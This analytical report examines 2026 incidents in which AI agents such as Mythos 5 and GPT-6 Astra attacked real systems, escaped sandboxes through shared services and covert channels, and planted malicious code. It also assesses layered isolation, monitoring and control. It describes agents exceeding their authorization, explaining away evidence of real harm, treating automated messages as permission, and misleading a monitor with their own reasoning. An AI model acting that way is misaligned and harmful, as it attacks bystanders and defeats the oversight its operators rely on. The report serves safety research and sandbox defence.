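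Opus 4.7 questioned its authorization unprompted in only 1.5 percent of reruns. When asked directly, it said 75 percent of the time that it was authorized. When the researchers then asked who had given that authorization, it acknowledged every time that nobody had authorized an attack on a real company's live system.

Resampling makes the research model's decision to stop much less reassuring. When the model was replayed from the moment it recognized the company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of continuations. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 - 0.945^10) and within 400 about 90 percent of the time. But if its decisions depend on one another, as Anthropic thinks possible, a model that has decided to carry on may never stop.

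### What Anthropic changed its mind about

In July, Anthropic concluded that the incidents were mainly operational failures because its models had believed they were in a simulation. The prompt had ruled out internet access, so the models took the real systems they encountered, "arguably reasonably", to be part of that simulation. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three then known to be involved, had stopped on its own. This was consistent with better models behaving better, though Anthropic warned at the time that three isolated cases could not establish this.

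By September the company had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now found two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The revision is more credible because it goes against Anthropic's interest. A flaw in the company's own models is a more awkward explanation than a contractor's open connection. Anthropic still believes that properly isolating the test machines would have prevented all of the incidents. It also found no sign that the agents had pursued goals of their own, worked with other agents or hidden evidence of what they had done.

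Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the incident periods. An outside check is useful because Anthropic chose which experiments to run on its own models and relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results.

### The case for honest confusion

A well-meaning person might have made some of the same mistakes. The prompt was false, and security exercises often contain realistic details, so a convincing website is weak evidence that a test has leaked onto the internet. Much of the agents' training had also taken place in simulations, where assuming a website was fake would usually have been correct.

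Suppose an agent starts with a one in 1,000 chance that its supposedly sealed test is connected to the internet. If it then sees something ten times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation, it should raise its estimate to only about 1 percent. Three such signs, if they are independent, should raise it to about 50 percent. But the signs may not be independent, because a very good copy of the internet would produce them all. An agent that allows for this can reason honestly and still wrongly believe for a long time that it is in a simulation.

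This explanation fits Opus 4.7 moderately well. The model had drawn a careless conclusion about what it was allowed to do, and it mostly held back when the researchers gave it evidence that the conclusion was wrong.

Mythos 5's behavior is much harder to explain as confusion about the facts. If confusion had been the cause, evidence that changed its view of the facts should also have changed its behavior. Its written view changed a great deal, but its behavior hardly changed. Even an agent that believes a target is probably fake should hesitate at a 10 percent chance of attacking real people. When Mythos 5 conceded some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent of cases. In 56 percent, it withdrew the concession and insisted that there was no risk.

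### The case for motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion because it is convenient. An agent with an unfinished task would find it convenient to conclude that its targets are fake, because it could then carry on.

Anthropic showed each result from the incident, without the preceding context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labeled the evidence as real for only about 1 percent of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66 percent versus 31 percent, while it was examining whether the system was real.

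Shortly after Mythos 5 settled on its plan, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, almost none did, although the evidence for this had been accumulating. It acknowledged possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answers, in 27 percent of them compared with 13 percent otherwise.

None of these results proves a motive. A result viewed alone may look real because nothing before it claims that everything is simulated, so the 79 percent figure reflects the loss of context as well as the loss of incentive. The fall in acknowledgments may have had less to do with any wish to continue than with the wording of the agent's own notes. During a long run, an agent periodically replaces its older record with a summary it has written, a step called compaction. Mythos 5's acknowledgments dropped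 to nearly zero after the first compaction and jumped to about 40 percent after the second.

Anthropic also tried to examine the model's internal activity with tools that translate it into words. In 44 (19 percent) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, one tool indicated that the model was representing something as real. Such tools can invent explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

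### Asking an agent and watching it act

AISI ran the most informative test of the two explanations on its own July incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) compacted the agent's record from just before the attack into a summary, then edited it to include evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In some trials, they gave the model this summary and let it continue its task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the outside world. In others, they gave it the same summary and asked whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

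After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. After 16 edits, it still attacked in every trial. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true attack rate could plausibly be between about 3 and 31 percent.

The model had the same summary in both settings and gave the right answer when asked, so ignorance can't explain the difference. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may have taught it to judge such situations correctly in conversation but may not have carried over as well to long, difficult tasks.

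They also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models made about the maintainer. In one, Mythos 5 noticed a file of instructions for AI coding assistants and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, but human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every invalid argument they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite view, so this is good evidence of bias. It is weaker evidence of a motive, because a model trained mostly in simulations might favor that view even if it gained nothing by doing so.

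The same experiment supports a third explanation, that an agent absorbed in a task may never consider whether its target is real. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. An agent that doesn't consider the question is neither honestly confused about the answer nor inventing one. Together with the momentum effect, this could explain much of the behavior that looks motivated.

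The problem was worst in Mythos 5, but six of the seven models in this part of the study, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked, though this may be partly because it more often suspected that researchers were testing it.

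Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day in October. The two groups shared findings as they worked, so their analyses are not fully independent. AISI was also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

### Replications that were themselves simulations

Both organizations built new tests to measure how common the behavior is, using another AI model to simulate the outside world. In Anthropic's version, agents faced a capture-the-flag task that they could solve only by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person, in 82 percent of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, were 31 and 33 percent.

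These percentages don't predict how often the models would misbehave on real tasks. The AI model simulating the outside world actively pushed the agents toward bad behavior, and nobody knows how often real tasks combine an impossible goal with unclear permission. The bigger problem is that in every run with a severely harmful action, the agent had correctly written that its surroundings were at least partly fake. An agent that attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake would score badly on this test but do no harm in real use.

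In September AISI reported tests of GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). In the simulated tasks, every permitted approach had failed and internet access seemed to be open by chance. Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 percent and GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, in none. These rates may be too low because some runs ended before the agent could get that far.

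OpenAI reports that, in its own tests, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Both findings can be true, since a model may break fewer rules on average and still behave worse in some situations. For containment, behavior when a task has no permitted solution and the agent has an open connection is probably more relevant than the average.

Astra often noticed that it was in a simulation, sometimes citing real errors. It also cited errors that didn't exist. For example, it called a 64-character string suspicious for having only 63 characters. Within a single run, it might describe the same target as real at one point and simulated at another, and attack it anyway. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may explain part of the increase over earlier models, but they can't say how much.

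### Why an agent's own account cannot settle it

An honestly confused agent and one making excuses would both write that the target is simulated. An agent that decided to continue for some other reason might add the same explanation afterwards. Follow-up questions don't reliably distinguish these cases, because the answers depend on how the questions are worded and on who the agent thinks will read the answers.

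An agent's account of its actions can also mislead whoever is watching it. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the agent's reasoning, because it accepted the reasoning that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. But hiding the reasoning does not always help. In the research model's case, the same monitor raised an alarm only because the agent had written about the harm it was causing, and found nothing to flag in the actions alone.

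A better test would keep the evidence fixed and change what the agent gains from each conclusion. Concluding that a system was real would stop the agent from finishing the task in one version and let it finish in the other. An honestly confused agent should judge the evidence the same way in both versions, while a motivated one should conclude that the system is real more often when that helps it. The researchers would need to keep the full record in both versions, so that only the incentive changed, and use surroundings realistic enough that the agent couldn't correctly dismiss them as fake.

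In a related test, Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a task that had become impossible and promised not to penalize the model for using it. When Anthropic reran the task from the point where the target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. Its earlier persistence therefore depended heavily on having no acceptable way to stop, which suggests that pressure to finish was at least part of the cause.

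On the present evidence, honest confusion can't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. There is good evidence that its reasoning was biased, but it is unclear whether the bias came from wanting to finish the task, from habits learned in simulations or from momentum. The cause affects which fix to try first. Accurate information about the environment should help a confused agent, but an agent that explains away such information needs different training or a barrier that holds whatever the agent concludes.

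### How far an operator can rely on restraint

Clear rules help a good deal. Souly and colleagues took ten scenarios in which Astra often misbehaved and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. It probably helped that the agent read the rule before it had started to misbehave. At the lower rate, an operator running 100 such tasks could still expect about eight attacks.

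Astra also asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 percent of runs on those scenarios, which the two earlier OpenAI models never did. No person was there to answer, so the harness sent its standard message telling the agent to proceed using its best judgment. In 44 percent of runs, Astra treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was automated. A harness that denied requests by default, or paused until a person replied, would make much better use of an agent's willingness to ask.

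Newer models are more restrained only in some situations. When Anthropic gave Opus 5 the Mythos 5 transcript at the point of decision, it declined to take the harmful step every time, but it almost never declined when given the research model's transcript at a similar point. Continuing another model's transcript for a single turn is an artificial test, but the contrast suggests that good behavior in one incident is weak evidence of good behavior in the next.

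Restraint also depends on a developer's training choices. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, because early evidence suggested that the impossible tasks might make the model lazy. Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. In a later comparison, it rated biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, where 1 is best. A version trained on more such tasks averaged 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

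An operator who relies on an agent's restraint therefore relies on the developer's decisions, which the operator usually can't inspect and which may change with the next model.

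## Whether stronger isolation holds

An operator who can't rely on an agent's restraint needs barriers that work whatever the agent concludes. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, warns against managing the risk with prompts or a model's built-in safeguards alone. Security engineers believe good barriers would work, and the year's failures don't refute them, because most of the sandboxes that failed fell well short of what engineers recommend. OpenAI's agents shared a login and a service with internet access, and Irregular's test machines were online.

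A well-built sandbox is a harder test of the engineering view. If it fails to contain today's best agents, weak engineering can't be the main reason that agents are hard to contain.

### What each measure changes and costs

If every run has its own virtual machine, an agent can no longer escape by exploiting a flaw in a container's kernel. If the operator deletes the machine afterwards, the agent also can't leave anything there for the next run. The drawback is mostly the extra computing power, because each machine needs its own operating system. If that took 200 megabytes of memory, for example, 10,000 simultaneous runs would need two terabytes before any agent did any work. A large laboratory can afford the hardware, but a small developer who chose containers because they start quickly may not want to switch.

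Blocking network access by default probably closes more routes than any other measure, because it blocks the ones nobody has thought of along with the known ones. It also reduces the agent's usefulness the most. The agent can't look anything up or install a missing package, so somebody has to work out what it will need and copy it in beforehand. If they forget something, the task may become impossible. This happened with the spreadsheet task of 8 May, when a network block led the agent to attack the package service. A stricter sandbox can therefore give agents more reason to attack it, unless the operator checks that every task can be done offline.

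Removing shared services and credentials stops one agent's discovery from helping the rest. But each run then needs its own login and its own copy of any software it uses. Agents that are supposed to work together also need a channel that the operator controls. The Australian guidance recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly, which limits how long a stolen login can be used but gives staff more to administer.

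Independent layers protect against the failure of any one of them, but each added layer can also wrongly block legitimate work. If each of three layers breaks 2 percent of legitimate runs, about 6 percent of those runs will fail (1 - 0.98^3), and staff will be tempted to add exceptions. The security engineer akingscote (2026), in *Sandboxing and AI*, calls sandboxing agents a "delicate balance", because operators restrict an agent's permissions while also asking it to do a lot of privileged work.

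Isolation also does little to hide what is already inside the sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported a test of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Without escaping, and despite some countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Knowing whose sandbox it is in can help an agent guess what lies outside.

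### How layers combine

Suppose a sandbox has three layers, such as a virtual machine, a network block on that machine and a firewall around the whole cluster, and each fails in 1 percent of runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.01^3 of runs, or one in a million. If two layers share a component and fail together, they count as one layer, and the figure rises to 0.01^2, or one in 10,000. Over 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one agent gets out is then about 10 percent (1 - 0.9999^1,000).

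OpenAI's sandbox had a weakness of this kind in July, since its network controls protected it only as long as the package service did.

All the layers can also share a weakness that doesn't cause most of their failures. The bottom row of the table shows a hypothetical case where one failure in 20 comes from something that opens all three layers at once, such as a stolen administrator login.

| Arrangement of three layers | All fail in one run | At least one escape in 1,000 runs | At least one escape in 20,000 runs |
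|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 2% |
| Two share a component and fail together | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 86% |
| One failure in 20 is common to all three | About 1 in 2,000 | 39% | Almost certain |

The last column matters because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July. At that scale, probably only the fully independent layers would hold. In the bottom row, a fourth layer with the same weakness would add almost nothing, so an operator would do better to find and remove that weakness. But the weakness may return. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident notes that accidental gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks.

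These figures also assume that every run starts from scratch. If agents can leave notes for one another, a layer stays broken once any agent has found a way through it. At a 1 percent chance per run, agents need about 100 runs on average to break each of the three layers in turn, so a sandbox that should fail once in a million runs fails after about 300. This may be the best reason to remove shared storage, since without it agents have to get through every layer in a single run. Monitoring also helps, because it gives staff a chance to stop the agents and repair a broken layer before the next one fails.

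### What OpenAI changed

In July OpenAI began requiring every workload in the research environment where the agents had escaped to run in a small virtual machine. At first it denied all of these workloads outbound network access. By 25 July it had also stopped training and using the research model behind most of the attack and the models derived from it.

OpenAI then redesigned the environment. High-risk workloads may no longer reach the internet, directly or through another system, and can get online material only from a service that stores copies of pages. Separate network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster limit what the workloads can contact. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised machine from changing its own network limits. The new design is close to what engineers would recommend, and it addresses the fault in the old one, where one service could undo the network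 block.

When OpenAI published its plan, it was still developing tools that would use its own models to test the sandboxes regularly. It was also still working on a way to halt every test of a given type at once, and a system to end a test automatically if the staff on call didn't respond.

In late September, about two months after the first changes, an agent got out again. Green reports that OpenAI caught it using an indirect route to reach a chatbot on the internet, and paused further reinforcement learning on its latest internal model. The incident shows how hard it is to cut a computer off from the network completely, since one that can't open a web page may still exchange small amounts of data with the outside. Lampson described the same problem in 1973 in his work on covert channels.

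OpenAI then went further, saying in October that its frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes this as building an offline world for the models. The company also used a large amount of computing power to have its strongest models attack the new boundaries.

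Those attacks are the most direct evidence so far on whether strong isolation holds. OpenAI reports that its agents escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated from each other. Three of the measures above (a separate virtual machine, no network, and no shared services) each failed at least once, so an operator shouldn't rely on any one of them, however well built. The result is credible partly because it embarrasses OpenAI, which had spent three months strengthening these boundaries.

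OpenAI's findings are less damaging to the engineering view than they first appear. OpenAI directed its agents to attack the boundaries, so the findings show what agents can do when they try, and it used the results to strengthen the defenses before resuming training. If an agent escapes its virtual machine but then finds no network connection, the next layer has still contained it. The engineering view predicts that single layers will sometimes fail, and it would be seriously undermined only if agents kept getting through all the layers together.

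### What AISI changed, and what the changes cost

AISI had a different problem. In July, its agents had misused a permitted connection without breaking out of anything. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised three changes before resuming them. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. It had help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency.

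AISI calls this only the first phase of the work, and it resumed most but not all of its evaluations. AISI had originally allowed internet access because real attackers have it, so tests with tighter controls may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker.

Earlier in July, AISI had published an exercise in which frontier models searched its own cloud systems for misconfigurations and found some. AISI says the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results. Such a search is a sensible way to find an accidental opening like Irregular's, but it would not have prevented AISI's own incident that month, because that connection was open on purpose.

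Stronger isolation has also slowed the laboratories' work. The News International's *Anthropic resumes external AI model testing after security breach incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for about a month, then restarted them with stricter safeguards. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explained how new safeguards were affecting its pace of model development. If a company's competitors don't accept similar delays, it will be under pressure to shorten its own.

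An offline sandbox is also much easier to use during training than afterwards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, places sandboxes at the research stage. Once OpenAI's own staff start using a model, the emphasis moves to alignment tests and close monitoring. This shift is hard to avoid, because an agent that answers email or maintains a live service needs access to the email account or service. Even very effective isolation may therefore protect the public mainly from models that aren't yet publicly available.

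### Zero Energy

In the December results, both Astra models broke into Zero Energy, a hardened AISI network, in every completed run. AISI built the network with the security firm SpecterOps and followed many recommended defensive practices. Some people may take these results as proof that no defense will hold.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
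| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78 percent, but even that rate would leave a defender with little protection.

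The conditions favored the models, which had a head start, no defenders to face, and their cybersecurity safeguards turned off. Thesis9 points out that the result doesn't mean anyone with the public version could break into a real company. For containment, though, the year's incidents showed that missing safeguards and absent defenders are fairly realistic conditions.

The bigger difference is that an agent breaking out of a sandbox can have far less to attack than one breaking into a company network. A company network exists so that many people and programs can reach one another, and an attacker needs only one usable path through it. If, for illustration, a network exposes 50 services and an agent has an independent 5 percent chance of getting through each one, it will get through at least one 92 percent of the time (1 - 0.95^50). If a sandbox exposes two such services, the figure is about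 10 percent. A defender can cut a sandbox down to two services, or none, but a company could not operate if it did the same to its network.

Zero Energy is more relevant to what happens after an agent gets out. In July, OpenAI's agents went from the package service into a research cluster through an ordinary network attack. An operator who relies on the internal network to stop an escaped agent should therefore take Zero Energy's result seriously. But the result is weak evidence that an agent could get out of an offline virtual machine. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't test this, because it tests containers and relies on a virtual machine to keep the agents in.

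AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other companies' models. Operators would learn more about real networks if the exercise included active defenders. To learn about sandboxes, AISI would have to reverse the exercise and start the agent inside a small, sealed system.

### Whether containment is impossible in principle

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) considered how to test an AI system with human-level abilities and unknown motives. It warned that the test itself might be dangerous, because many goals would give such a system a reason to tamper with its test environment, copy itself to the internet, or persuade its operators to do something harmful. The paper still treated containment as an engineering problem, and set out requirements, available methods and weaknesses that needed more work.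 Ten years later, OpenAI's agents did tamper with the software that ran their commands.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca and colleagues made the stronger claim that total containment of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, is impossible in principle because of a basic limit on what computers can work out. They start by supposing that somebody has written a checker that takes any program and its input and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people.

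A perfect checker, which could always tell whether a program would do something harmful, can't exist. For any program T that does no harm itself, someone could write a new program that runs T and then does something harmful if T finishes. The new program is harmful exactly when T finishes, so the checker could determine whether T finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every case.

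The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single method can judge every possible program correctly, which leaves open whether someone can establish the safety of a particular system. In 2009, for example, Klein and colleagues proved that the code of seL4, a small operating system kernel, does what its specification requires, assuming that the hardware and a few other parts work correctly.

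Isolation also doesn't require anyone to predict what a program will do. No general method can determine which programs will run forever, but an operator who switches the computer off after an hour knows that every program on it has stopped. Similarly, an operator who disconnects a computer from the network doesn't need to know whether the agent would have misused the connection. A cautious operator can also run only programs they can show to be safe, though this means rejecting some harmless ones.

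The argument is stronger when an operator wants something useful from the agent. A completely sealed agent is useless, so its answers and code have to leave the sandbox, and someone has to decide which of them are safe to use. No checker can make that decision correctly for every program an agent might write, and people reviewing the output can also make mistakes. The theorem is therefore a better argument against relying on perfect inspection of an agent's work than against building a strong sandbox. Neither paper shows how often today's agents would escape one.

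### A test of the layers

Running a whole sandbox and counting escapes is a poor way to check a claimed escape rate of one in a million, because it would take about three million runs without an escape. Testing the layers separately would take far fewer. Researchers could start one group of agents inside the sandbox as usual, give a second group full control of the virtual machine, and give a third control of everything except the last layer. Every agent would have a large token budget and instructions to get past the next layer.

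If the layers were independent, a hundred clean runs in each group would be enough. If all three layers failed together at a rate of one in a million runs or higher, the chance of seeing 300 clean runs would be at most 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 300 runs would cost about $50,000.

That calculation doesn't hold if the layers share a weakness, so researchers would also have to test whether the layers fail independently. They could disable one component at a time, such as the login system or the software that sets the network rules, and check which layers still held. The operator would have to replace or duplicate any component whose failure opened two layers. Researchers should also let some agents pass notes between runs, in case the agents can break the layers one at a time.

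Operators would need to repeat the test whenever they changed the sandbox or planned to run a much more capable model in it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The test results would be useful evidence in that documentation, particularly if an outside group ran the test.

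If agents sometimes got through one layer but almost never through all three, the engineering view would hold for models in training and testing, and the main problem would be persuading operators to accept the cost. If agents kept finding separate ways through every layer, even after repairs to them, operators would have to rely much more on how developers train their agents, or not run the most capable ones.
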